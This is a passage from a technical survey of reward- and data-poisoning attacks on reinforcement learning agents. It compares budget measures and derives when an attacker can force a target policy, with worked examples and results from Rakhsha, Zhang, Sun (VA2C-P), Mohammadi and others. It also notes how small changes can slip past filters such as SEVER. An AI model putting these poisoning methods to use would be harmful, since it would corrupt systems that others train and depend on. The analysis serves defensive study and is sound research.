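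Total corruption is the sum of the absolute changes to rewards over the whole run. Capping it limits the product of the changes' frequency and average size, but the attacker can still choose between a few large changes and many small ones. In the maze, where left is worth 7 more than right, an attacker who wants the mouse to go right could subtract 8 from the reward for going left, or subtract 4 from it and add 4 to the crumb on the right. Either way, going right becomes better by 1. Splitting the change halves Δ, but the attacker then has to alter the reward in every episode instead of only when the mouse goes left. If the mouse goes left in 5% of 1,000 episodes, total corruption is 400 with the penalty alone and 4,000 with the split change.

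In a related result, Xu and Singh found that total corruption didn't rise steadily with Δ. A larger penalty adds more corruption each time, but the learner incurs it less often.

### Tolerances the attacker sets

Subtracting exactly 7 from the left turn would make the two directions equally good. Subtracting 8 gives the target policy an optimality margin of 1, meaning that its return under the corrupted rewards is 1 higher than that of the best alternative. A larger margin makes the target easier to learn from noisy data but requires more corruption. A margin near zero is fragile. When Xu and Singh made Δ very small, the learner's actions were sometimes about as far from the target as with no attack, which suggests that the target was no longer the best policy.

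With continuous actions, the attacker also needs a matching radius, because a learner will hardly ever reproduce a torque or steering angle exactly. Luo and colleagues count an action as a match if it lies within a distance $r_a$ of the target action. They used $r_a = 0.0625$ where the action is one number between −1 and 1, and 0.31 where it is two such numbers. If distance is Euclidean and the target is not near the edge of the action range, these radii cover about 6% and 8% of the possible actions, so they are about equally strict. With five numbers, a radius of 0.31 would cover only 0.05%.

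A wider radius makes the attack easier, since more policies count as successes and the learner is more likely to hit an acceptable action while exploring. It also makes success a weaker result, because the learner's actions can be further from the target. Luo and colleagues report that PPO policies trained under attack matched the target in more than 98% of cases, but that figure applies only to a radius of 0.0625.

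The radius causes more trouble if the attacker builds it into the reward by penalizing every action outside it equally. Xu and Singh point out that with a wide radius the learner can settle anywhere inside, possibly far from the target, while with a narrow one it may rarely find the unpenalized region. They suggest there may be no radius that avoids both problems. Their own attack makes the penalty proportional to the distance from the target action, which rewards the learner for getting closer.

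### Tolerances for the learner and the defender

Sun and colleagues use a threshold for how much policy change counts as damage. They measure the change as the largest difference, in any state, between the policy after a corrupted update and the one that clean data would have produced. Their stability radius is the least attack power that can cause that much change. The analyst chooses the threshold, and a higher one makes the same update look more robust.

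Even a low threshold can allow a sizeable loss. Sun and colleagues bound the return lost when the policy changes by no more than the threshold. With γ = 0.99 and a total variation threshold of 0.01, their bound is about 6 times the largest advantage. Raising the threshold to 0.1 increases the bound to over 400 times the largest advantage.

The trust-region limit $d_{KL}$ restricts how far the new policy can move from the old one, whereas the damage threshold compares two possible new policies. At $d_{KL} = 0.01$, a clean update and a corrupted one can each move the policy by about 0.07 on average over the visited states, so the two results can differ by about 0.14, and by more in individual states. The learner's designer sets $d_{KL}$. Lowering it reduces the harm from each corrupted update, but it also slows ordinary learning and the repair of earlier damage.

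The defender may also set a variance threshold. FPG relies on SEVER, a filter that discards records with unusually strong influence on the regression. In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the filter removes records only while the variance of this influence across records exceeds a threshold. The filter discards clean but noisy data if the threshold is too low and keeps outliers if it is too high.

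The version in their experiments removes a fixed share of the steps, 2ε, in four rounds instead of using such a threshold. The defender therefore has to supply an upper bound on ε and loses that share of the data even when nobody attacks. This bound is easy to set too low because it has to cover the worst single batch, not the average over the run. With ε = 1%, the filter removes 500 steps from a batch of 25,000, but a HalfCheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so at least half of a fully corrupted episode gets through.

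### The same letters for different quantities

In these papers, the letter ε alone has four meanings. The table translates the symbols that are easiest to confuse.

| Paper | Its symbol | Meaning | Notation used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ε | Share of episodes the attacker may alter | ε |
| | δ, in the attack | Factor applied to the reversed rewards | $m$ |
| | δ, in the TRPO settings | Trust-region limit | $d_{KL}$ |
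| | $K$, in the attack model | Number of training episodes | In words ($K$ counts updates) |
| Sun and colleagues | ε | Largest total change to the data of one update | $p$ |
| | $C$ | Number of updates the attacker may corrupt | $C$ |
| | δ | Policy change that counts as damage | In words |
| Xu and Singh | $B$ | Largest change to one reward | Δ |
| | $C$ | Sum of absolute reward changes over the run | Total corruption |
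| | ε | Average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions | In words |
| | δ | Average distance from the best actions while an efficient learner trains | In words |
| Luo and colleagues | $\lvert\tau\rvert$ | Number of steps at which the attacker replaces the action | Number of poisoned steps |
| | $r_a$ | Distance within which an action counts as a match | Matching radius |
| | $\Delta_{min}$ | Smallest gap in value between the best acceptable policy and the worst action | In words (unrelated to Δ) |
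| Sasnauskas and colleagues | ε | Chance that the attacker supplies the reward at a given step | Share of poisoned steps |
| | $B$ | Soft limit on the size of the reward changes | In words |
| | $C$ | Number of past steps the attacker can draw on | In words |

A soft limit is one the attacker may exceed. In the setup of Sasnauskas and colleagues, exceeding $B$ adds a penalty to the attacker's objective, so the attacker can still make larger changes if the damage outweighs the penalty.

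### One training run in several units

Suppose a learner trains for one million steps in batches of 2,048, which gives about 488 updates, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. With ε = 1%, the attacker can alter 10 of the 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 steps. Ten consecutive episodes can fit into five batches, while ten scattered ones fall into 10 to 20 batches, because an episode can straddle two. The same ε can therefore correspond to an attack count of anywhere from 5 to 20 batches.

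Suppose a different attacker may change rewards by up to Δ = 1 on 10% of the steps, or 100,000 steps. These changes can total up to 100,000 reward units. If the true reward is 1 at every step, reward flips with $m = 9$ can reach the same total in only 10,000 steps, because each flip turns 1 into −9, a change of 10. The table compares the two attacks, assuming that each flipped episode falls in its own batch and that the smaller changes come at every tenth step.

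| Measure | Flip with $m = 9$ in 10 episodes | Change of 1 at every tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated fraction ε | 1% | 100% |
| Share of poisoned steps | 1% | 10% |
| Attack count $C$ | 10 | 488 |
| Largest change to one reward | 10 | 1 |
| Power $p$ in a corrupted update | 7.0 | 0.32 |
| Total corruption | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A paper could fairly describe either attack as small, because the flip affects very few episodes and the steady change hardly alters any single reward. The flip reverses the expected direction of ten updates and leaves the other 478 alone. The steady change shifts the average reward in a batch by no more than 0.1, but it can push every update the same way. Even when their totals are equal, which attack does more harm depends on the learner and on how well the attacker places the changes. At $m = 64$, the flip's total rises to 650,000 while ε stays at 1%.

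Attacks on actions are even harder to compare with attacks on rewards. One shove at the junction of the maze uses one poisoned step and reduces the mouse's reward by 7. In the corridor, where the mouse can only walk forward, a shove may change nothing. Converting poisoned steps into reward units would require knowing the value of every action in every state.

### Why large and small changes need different defences

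In a batch of 20 episodes, ten in each direction, one record with an extreme false reward was enough to make the mouse prefer the crumb. Suppose the learner knows that rewards in this maze always lie between 0 and 10, and clips every recorded reward to that range. An attacker can then do the most damage to a left-going episode by recording the cheese as 0. One such record lowers the fitted slope from 7 to 6.1, so the mouse still learns to go left. To reverse the update, the attacker would have to falsify eight of the 20 episodes.

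Clipping works only if the learner knows the range of clean rewards. Zhang and colleagues allow clean rewards to be unbounded, so clipping could distort uncorrupted data. Their filter instead compares each record with the rest of the batch. It works best against large corruptions. In their Humanoid experiments, it detected corrupted data more reliably as $m$ increased.

Small changes to rewards are much harder for a filter to detect. If the attacker records the cheese as 0 in eight of the ten left-going episodes, the two true records stand out, and a filter would probably remove them first. The learner's protection here comes from the share of honest data. Zhang and colleagues prove that when false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the squared error of the ordinary NPG regression is at most proportional to the corrupted share of the batch, plus a term that shrinks as the batch grows. Collecting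 more data reduces only that last term. To reduce the rest, the designer has to lower the corrupted share, for instance by checking some rewards against an independent source.

An attacker who knows the defence can choose to make changes just small enough to pass the filter, but then needs many more of them to reverse the direction of an update.

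## When can an attacker force a chosen policy at all?

A budget limits what an attacker may change, but there may be no permitted change that would produce the target policy. Researchers usually treat this as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change that would make the target policy the best one.

### The cheapest change that makes a policy best

Following Rakhsha and colleagues, write $\rho^\pi$ for the average reward per step of policy $\pi$, $\pi^\dagger$ for the target policy and $\kappa$ for the optimality margin. An attacker who replaces the reward function $R$ with $\hat R$ solves

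$$\min_{\hat R}\ \|\hat R - R\|_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho^{\,\pi^\dagger} \ge \hat\rho^{\,\pi} + \kappa \ \text{ for every other deterministic policy } \pi,$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the average under the false rewards. The norm sets what counts as cheap. With $q=1$ the cost is the sum of the absolute changes over all pairs of state and action, and with $q=\infty$ it is the largest single change.

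A task with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attacker only needs to compare the target with its 100 neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. When the target doesn't have to beat the other policies by a margin, this follows from ordinary policy improvement. If some policy earns more than the target, its action has a positive advantage over the target's in at least one state, and switching in that state alone raises the average reward. The paper also proves that the same check works with a margin, provided every policy keeps visiting every state.

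False rewards don't change how often a fixed policy visits each state, so every condition is linear in $\hat R$. The problem is convex and always has a solution. The cost depends on

$$\chi_\kappa(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho^{\text{neighbour}} - \rho^{\,\pi^\dagger} + \kappa}{\mu(s)}\right]^+ ,$$

where the neighbour takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\mu(s)$ is the share of time it spends there, and $[x]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The numerator is how far the neighbour's average has to fall. If the neighbour spends only a quarter of its time in $s$, the reward there has to fall four times as far. Subtracting $\chi_\kappa(s,a)$ from every non-target reward therefore meets all the conditions exactly, and the cheapest attack lies between

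$$\frac{\omega}{2}\,\|\chi_\kappa\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\hat R - R\|_q \;\le\; \|\chi_\kappa\|_q .$$

The factor $\omega$ measures how much the next-state distributions of different actions overlap. It is 1 if all actions in all states lead to the same distribution.

Suppose a task has a single state, the target action has reward 0.5, the alternative has reward 0.6, and the margin is 0.1. Then $\chi = 0.6 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2$ and $\omega = 1$, so the attacker must change at least one reward by 0.1 or more, but need not change any reward by more than 0.2. An attacker who leaves the target action's reward alone must lower the alternative's by 0.2, to 0.4. Splitting the change between the two actions, as in the maze, halves the largest change to 0.1, the lower bound.

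Forcing a policy is harder for an attacker who can change only the transitions. It is impossible in the one-state task, because every action leads back to the same state, and in larger tasks where all rewards are equal. Changing the transitions also changes the visiting frequencies, so the optimisation is no longer convex in general.

Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on a simple attack, which redirects non-target actions to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. Suppose the attacker must keep at least a fraction $c$ of each original transition probability. After the redirection, the target action is better than the alternative by at least

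$$\beta(s,a) = R(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - R(s,a) + \mathbb E[V(s')] - V_{\min} - c\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}),$$

where $V$ is the value under the target policy and $s'$ is the state that follows the target action. The attack works wherever $\beta \ge \kappa(1+D)$, with $D$ the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy. The factor $1+D$ appears because a neighbour returns to $s$ within $1+D$ steps on average, and so spends at least $1/(1+D)$ of its time there. The cost is at most $2\|\Lambda\|_q$, where

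$$\Lambda = \frac{\chi_0+\kappa(1+D)}{\chi_0+\beta}$$

wherever an alternative needs changing and zero elsewhere. There is also a lower bound of $c\,\omega\|\chi_0\|_\infty/(2\|V\|_\infty)$. In their four-state example, reward attacks worked at every margin, while transition attacks became impossible above a margin of 0.85.

### Why the cost can grow more slowly than training

These costs are for a single change to the environment. During training, the cost grows each time the learner receives a changed reward. If the attacker changes only the alternative's reward, the cost stops growing once the learner stops choosing the alternative.

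Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always following the best policy. In the one-state task, with the alternative's reward lowered to 0.4, each choice of the alternative adds 0.1 to the regret measured in false rewards. A learner with regret $G$ has therefore chosen the alternative $G/0.1 = 10\,G$ times. The attacker changes the reward by 0.2 each time, so total corruption is $2\,G$.

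Suppose $G$ grows as the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the regret is 100 and the total corruption is 200. After a million steps, they are 1,000 and 2,000, so training a hundred times longer requires only ten times as much corruption. An attacker who splits the change adds 0.1 of corruption at every step, for a total of 100,000 over the million steps.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove the general version for any learner whose expected regret grows more slowly than time. They tested it on UCRL, an algorithm that makes optimistic estimates of actions it has rarely tried. On the four-state task with a margin of 0.1, averaged over 20 runs, the learner adopted the target policy and the attack cost per step fell towards zero. When the attacker could also alter the target's own rewards or transitions, the total attack cost grew in proportion to time.

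A larger margin can even reduce the total penalty the attacker applies. With margin $\kappa$, each penalty is $0.1+\kappa$, but the learner chooses the alternative only $G/\kappa$ times, so the total is $G\,(1 + 0.1/\kappa)$. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 1 lowers this total from $2\,G$ to $1.1\,G$ if the regret stays the same. The regret may change, though, because larger penalties also widen the range of rewards the learner must handle.

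The saving disappears if the data already exist. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates the environment from a fixed dataset and then plans. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, the attacker can always force the target policy by changing rewards, but the total corruption required grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. In the one-state task, a million records split evenly between the two actions would require 100,000 units of corruption.

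Ma and colleagues also found a learner that won't adopt some policies, however an attacker changes the rewards. It assumes that the environment is linear and that losses are quadratic, so it can learn only linear policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

### Environments with no cheap attack

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this kind of restriction into an exact test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each pair of state and action, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. The test looks for false parameters $\theta^\dagger_h$ that solve

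$$\kappa^* = \max\ \kappa \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
&Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \kappa,\\
&\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
&\|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2 \le \sqrt d .
\end{aligned}$$

The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state the target policy can reach, and the first covers every non-target action. The second leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. The third bounds the false rewards, where $d$ is the number of features. An instance is vulnerable if and only if $\kappa^* > 0$. Then, for any learner whose regret is sublinear in the number of episodes, some attack makes it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that is also sublinear. Otherwise the instance is intrinsically robust, and the cost of a successful attack is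 proportional to the length of training.

Whether the one-state task is vulnerable depends on its features. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can lower the alternative's reward to 0.4 without changing the target's, so the task is vulnerable. Suppose instead that the actions share a single feature, equal to 0.5 for the target and 0.6 for the alternative, with $\theta = 1$, so the rewards are the same as before. Keeping the target's reward at 0.5 then forces $\theta^\dagger = 1$, which leaves the alternative's reward at 0.6. So $\kappa^* = -0.1$ and the task is robust.

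The proof that a positive $\kappa^*$ is sufficient follows the regret argument. For necessity, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the standard learner LSVI-UCB, which fits action values by least squares to all past episodes and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If an attack kept this learner on the target policy with little corruption, true records of the target's rewards would accumulate and dominate the fit. The fitted values would then satisfy the conditions above with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if $\kappa^*$ is negative. When $\kappa^*$ is exactly zero, the argument covers only attacks of the form in the program. A robust instance therefore has at least one ordinary learner that resists attacks using little corruption. Other learners may not, and one that kept a separate average for each action would be vulnerable in the single-feature task.

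Realistic control tasks are not linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used an algorithm called CTRL to learn linear representations of HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. Different runs gave different representations of the same task, some vulnerable and some robust. The target policies were to run backwards in HalfCheetah, climb the wrong hill in MountainCar and hold the pendulum sideways at 90 degrees. For each task, they attacked 100 vulnerable and 100 robust representations for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the victim showed the target behaviour and whether total corruption stayed, on balance, below a straight line fitted to its first 500 steps.

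| Task | Vulnerable: target behaviour | Vulnerable: cost flattened | Robust: no target behaviour | Robust: cost did not flatten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 100% | 93% | 95% |

The test predicted the outcomes well, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that they have no guarantee for the original HalfCheetah environment, so the results don't show whether it is safe. They also obtained the two kinds of representation partly by stopping CTRL early, and a half-trained representation may be a poor basis for learning any behaviour, including the target. Training a clean victim on each representation would show how much this matters.

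The prediction is also sensitive to errors in the features, which CTRL has to learn in the control tasks. In synthetic linear MDPs, small errors in the features often changed the prediction. Noise in the reward parameters rarely did, except near the boundary, where agreement fell to 60% at the highest noise level.

None of the victims was on-policy. LSVI-UCB reuses every past episode, and the other victim, CTRL-UCB, builds on soft actor-critic, an off-policy method.

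### When each reward can change only a little

The reward attacks described so far could lower a reward as far as necessary, or as far as the bound on the parameters allowed. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change the reward at each step by at most Δ. The victim is a Q-learner, which keeps a table of action values, usually takes the action with the highest value, and explores at random a fixed share of the time. The paper calls an attack feasible if the expected number of steps on which the table disagrees with the target policy is finite.

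The limits come from comparing the victim with two imaginary learners on the same trajectory, one that always receives Δ too much and one that always receives Δ too little. At each update, the victim's values stay between theirs. The imaginary learners converge to the true optimal values $Q^*$ plus and minus $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the victim eventually stays within that range. This gives two safety thresholds:

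$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\big[\text{gap to the second-best action}\big], \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\big[\text{gap to the best target action}\big].$$

Both gaps start from the best action's value under $Q^*$. Below $\Delta_1$ the learner ends up with the optimal policy despite the attack. Below $\Delta_2$ it may not, but the attacker still can't hold it to the target policy. A third threshold guarantees success:

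$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\big[\text{gap to the best target action}\big].$$

Above $\Delta_3$, the attacker can raise the values of target actions and lower the values of other actions enough to reverse every preference. The attacker can do this with a fixed reward function, without watching the learner. At γ = 0.9, $\Delta_3$ is 19 times $\Delta_2$ if the same state determines both.

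To make the mouse prefer the crumb, the attacker must overcome a gap of 7, which gives $\Delta_2 = 0.35$ and $\Delta_3 = 6.65$. The attacker can raise the reward for the crumb by Δ and lower the rewards for the step to the left and the cheese by Δ each, though discounting reduces the change to the cheese to 0.9Δ. These changes total 2.9Δ, so the mouse prefers the crumb once Δ exceeds $7/2.9$, or about 2.4. This exact threshold lies between the two general ones, which are looser because they allow for false rewards that accumulate forever, whereas this episode ends after two steps.

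Zhang and colleagues tested a chain of five states with a reward at the right-hand end. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it reached the left end. $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ were both 0.0069, and $\Delta_3$ was 0.132. Under a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2, the learner's policy differed from the target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches the learner's table and uses temporary rewards to lead the learner to the target state. This took about 30 steps, but it required Δ = 1, the value of a fourth threshold, $\Delta_4$, that the researchers found by simulation.

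The fixed attack is slow because it must wait for the learner to reach the relevant states by random exploration, which can take time exponential in the number of states. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adaptive attack needs only polynomial time in grid worlds, if the attacker cares about very few states and Δ is large enough. They also found attacks that worked at Δ = 0.1, which is below $\Delta_3$, so exceeding $\Delta_3$ guarantees success but isn't necessary for it. At Δ = 0.1, adapting to the learner gave the attacker no advantage over the fixed attack.

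### When the attacker controls only another agent

Some attackers can't change the rewards or transitions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls another agent in the victim's environment. This peer has a default policy, which the attacker tries to change as little as possible.

In the smallest example, the attacker controls a peer that chooses $a$ or $b$. The victim gets a reward of 1 for matching that choice, 0 for a mismatch, and $r$ for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing, and this must beat the victim's other options by a margin of $\kappa$. If the peer plays $a$ with probability $x$, the victim's expected reward is $x$ for choosing $a$ and $1-x$ for choosing $b$, and the larger of these is at least 0.5. The attack therefore needs $r \ge 0.5+\kappa$, and the peer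 has to randomise. With $r = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, any $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6 works. With $r = 0.5$, no $x$ works, although an attacker who controlled rewards could raise $r$.

Feasibility is much harder to decide in larger environments. The peer's policy affects both what the victim earns in each state and how often the victim gets there, and the conditions multiply these two effects. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any solution exists is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, a problem about whether a logical formula can be true, into a two-agent environment. A fast method for deciding feasibility in every environment would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The attacker can still solve the problem efficiently if the peer doesn't affect transitions and every state stays reachable, because the conditions then become linear.

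The search algorithm solves this easy case repeatedly. At each step, it calculates how often the victim visits each state under the current peer policy, holds those frequencies fixed, and solves the resulting convex problem. Each action probability can change only slightly, by at most 0.01 in the main experiments, so the fixed frequencies stay nearly accurate. The algorithm then recalculates the true margin and repeats, finally returning the policy with the lowest attack cost among those that achieved the required margin. In a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse task, it found attacks with lower costs than versions that ignored attack cost or took large steps. It can still miss a solution, so a failed search doesn't prove that the attack is infeasible.

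Mohammadi and colleagues also ran the one experiment in this group with on-policy victims. In two simulated pushing tasks, PPO victims earned more the closer they came to a goal, and the attacker aimed to make them stop short of it. The researchers trained the attacker's neural network policy alongside a model of the victim, then trained new victims against it. When they gave enough weight to the target behaviour, these victims ended up closer to it than victims facing a random or hand-written peer. The experiment measured average distance from the target policy, so it shows that the attacker can steer PPO but not that it can force an exact policy.

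### What changes for policy-gradient learners

A margin makes the target policy the best one under the false rewards, but the learner still has to find it. Policy-gradient methods do find it in a small task with exact gradients. If the learner in the one-state task starts out choosing the target action 1% of the time, and the attacker has lowered the alternative's reward to 0.4, NPG with a step size of 1 reaches 50% after 46 updates. Total corruption then levels off at about 9.3 for each step in a batch. The plain policy gradient needs about 1,080 updates to reach 50%, because its gradient is small when one action is rare, and the attacker corrupts nearly every step in the meantime.

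The outcome is less certain when the learner trains on sampled data. If the policy chooses the target action once in 10,000 steps, a batch of 100 steps will almost never contain it. Once the value network has learned that the alternative yields a reward of 0.4, the alternative has an advantage of zero and the policy stops changing. The attacker then applies 0.2 of corruption per step indefinitely, as if the learner had linear regret. The attacker can avoid this by starting early, while the policy still tries both actions.

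Poor exploration can also help the attacker, who can stop once the learner settles on the target policy, as with the mouse that almost never went left. The Q-learner would then discover the true rewards, since it explores at a fixed rate forever. The safety thresholds $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ depend on that exploration, so they don't protect a policy-gradient learner that stops trying other actions.

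Local optima are a further obstacle in continuous control. Suppose a policy has settled on a torque near −0.8 and samples only nearby torques. If the attacker makes +0.8 the best action by a wide margin but leaves the rewards around −0.8 unchanged, the policy's gradient will keep it at −0.8. The attacker also needs rewards that rise steadily from −0.8 to +0.8, which Xu and Singh's distance-based penalty provides. Checking only neighbouring policies may also be insufficient, because it relies on changing the action in one state without affecting the others, which a neural network with shared parameters may be unable to do.

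Intrinsic robustness may not carry over either. In the single-feature version of the one-state task, LSVI-UCB resists because its value estimates must be proportional to the feature. A policy-gradient learner can use the same feature differently, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{\theta\phi}$. If the attacker lowers the alternative to 0.4, the exact gradient is

$$\pi(\text{target})\,\pi(\text{alternative})\,(0.6-0.5)\,(0.4-0.5) < 0 .$$

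Gradient ascent therefore lowers θ, which makes the target action more likely. As the learner chooses the alternative less often, the attacker needs to corrupt the feedback less often, so an attack with little total corruption succeeds against this learner in a task that counts as robust.

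## How does an attacker who sees the training data choose what to change?

The most efficient ways to force a policy on a learner use the environment's true rewards and transition probabilities. An attacker who sees only the learner's data knows neither, and has to decide what to change in each batch before the learner uses it. Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P) is built for this situation. Sun and colleagues first posted it in 2020 and published it in 2021 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, where they presented it as the first poisoning method for policy-based deep reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) places it in a small group of attacks from 2021 to 2025 that have to learn how to attack from interaction.

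### The full problem, and why the attacker can't solve it

Let $O_k$ be the data the learner collects for update $k$, $\check O_k$ the version it receives, and $f$ the learner's update rule. The attacker would like to solve

$$\min_{\check O_1,\dots,\check O_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\pi_{k+1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
&\pi_{k+1} = f(\pi_k,\check O_k),\\
&U(O_k,\check O_k)\le p \ \text{ for every } k,\\
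&\check O_k \ne O_k \ \text{ for at most } C \text{ updates}.
\end{aligned}$$

The function $U$ measures the total change to one batch, and $L$ is the attacker's loss, either the learner's true return or the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy. The problem has two levels because $f$ is itself an optimisation. The attacker picks the data, and the learner then picks the policy that looks best on those data.

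Three obstacles rule out a direct solution. First, the data for later updates don't exist yet, and an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't simulate them. Second, the limit of $C$ updates makes the problem combinatorial. With $C = 100$ and $K = 1{,}000$, there are about $10^{140}$ ways to choose which updates to corrupt. Third, the loss is hard to calculate even for a single update. PPO's update has no formula for how one false reward alters the policy, and in an untargeted attack the loss is the return of a policy that nobody has run.

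Sun and colleagues therefore split the problem into two decisions, when to attack and how. At each update, the attacker looks for the change that most harms the next policy. This greedy plan always stays within the limits of the full problem, because each update has its own limit on attack power. It may not be the best plan, though, because a greedy attacker will pass over a change that does the learner little harm now but keeps it away from states where it would have learned a great deal. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues derive a necessary condition for the greedy plan to be optimal over two updates, assuming that the environment and the policies are deterministic. Roughly, the changes to the first batch that lower the next policy's return fastest must also be the ones that lower the following policy's return fastest. For a simple learner, the attacker can check this condition afterwards,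 but not beforehand.

### When to attack: the stability radius

An attacker with only $C$ attacks should spend them on updates where a limited change to the data has a large effect on the policy. The stability radius, the least power that changes the policy by more than a chosen threshold, measures how vulnerable an update is. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that clean data would produce, $\check\pi'$ the one that corrupted data produce, and $\nu$ the amount of policy change that counts as damage. For a distance $d$ between action distributions, the radius of one update is

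$$\phi_\nu(f,\pi,O) = \inf\Big\{\,p : \text{some } \check O \text{ with } U(O,\check O)\le p \text{ gives } \max_s d\big[\pi'(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\check\pi'(\cdot|s)\big] > \nu \Big\}.$$

An update with a small radius is vulnerable. The radius depends on the algorithm, the old policy, the batch and the kind of data the attacker can alter.

In the maze, the effect of an attack depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Suppose a batch of 20 episodes, ten in each direction, contains 30 rewards, and $\nu$ is a change of 0.1 in the probability of going left. Under NPG with a step size of 0.1, clean data raise that probability from 50% to 67%, and an attacker needs a power of about 1.5 to hold it to 57%. Under TRPO, the step ignores the size of the gradient, so false rewards have no effect until they reverse the gradient, which takes a power of 2.4. The probability of going left then drops from 57%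 to 43%, a change of 0.14, and more power cannot increase the change. A policy with many parameters would respond more gradually, because false rewards can tilt the direction of the step without reversing it.

Sun and colleagues' bound on the lost return takes total variation as the distance. An attack weaker than the radius costs the learner at most

$$J(\pi') - J(\check\pi') \;\le\; \frac{4\nu^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}\big|A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big| \;+\; 2\nu\sum_s g(s)\max_a\big|A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big| ,$$

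where $g(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ under $\pi'$.

The first step of the proof, which comes from the analysis of TRPO, estimates the corrupted policy's return by adding up the advantages of its actions in the states that $\pi'$ visits. The corrupted policy visits somewhat different states, and the first term of the bound covers the resulting error. The second step uses the fact that a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state. Changing the action probabilities by $\nu$ in total variation can lower that average by at most $2\nu$ times the largest advantage, and adding this up over all visits gives the second term.

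The paper's main text gives only the first term, which is misleading for small changes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is larger when $\nu$ is below about 0.005. At $\nu = 0.001$, the full bound is about 0.24 times the largest advantage, while the first term alone is 0.04 times the largest advantage.

The bound is also one-sided. It guarantees that a small policy change does little harm, but a large change may be harmless too, and could even help the learner. VA2C-P still ranks updates only by how far the attacker can move the policy, and relies on the second decision to move it in a direction that harms the learner.

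### Spending C attacks over K updates

Finding the exact radius of an update would require trying many levels of power, so VA2C-P fixes the power at $p$ and measures how much policy change it causes. At every update, the attacker finds the best corruption it can, simulates the learner's update on both the clean and the corrupted batch, and records the difference $\hat\psi_k$ between the resulting policies. If that difference exceeds $\nu$, the radius is at most $p$. A smaller difference doesn't show that the radius is greater than $p$, since the attacker may have missed a better corruption. In the detailed algorithm, $\hat\psi_k$ is an average over the states in the batch, whereas the radius and the bound use the maximum over all states.

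The attacker then has to decide at once, without knowing whether a more vulnerable update will come along later. Having used $c$ attacks so far, it attacks update $k$ if $\hat\psi_k$ is no lower than the

$$1 - \frac{C-c}{K-k}$$

quantile of all the differences recorded so far, including the current one. The fraction is the number of attacks left divided by the number of updates still to come. If the attacker can still afford to corrupt a quarter of those, it attacks whenever the current difference ranks in about the top quarter.

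Here is the rule with invented numbers, for $K = 10$ updates and $C = 3$ attacks:

| Update $k$ | Policy change $\hat\psi_k$ | Attacks left ÷ updates to come | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 3/9 | 0.040 | Attack |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2/8 | 0.035 | Leave |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2/7 | 0.034 | Leave |
| 4 | 0.07 | 2/6 | 0.040 | Attack |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1/5 | 0.046 | Leave |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1/4 | 0.048 | Attack |

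If update 8 then offers a change of 0.09, the attacker has nothing left to spend on it. The rule also always attacks the first update, because its only comparison is with itself, and after that it attacks every new record, which may use up a small budget early. If the attacks are still unspent near the end, the threshold drops to the lowest value on the list and the attacker corrupts every remaining update until they run out. (As printed, the algorithm stops only when the count exceeds $C$, so it could make one attack too many. The example stops at $C$.)

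### How to attack: the adversarial critic

In a targeted attack, the attacker can calculate the loss directly by simulating the update and comparing the resulting policy with the target policy. In an untargeted attack, the attacker has to estimate the true return of the updated policy using only episodes from the current policy, because the updated policy hasn't been run yet.

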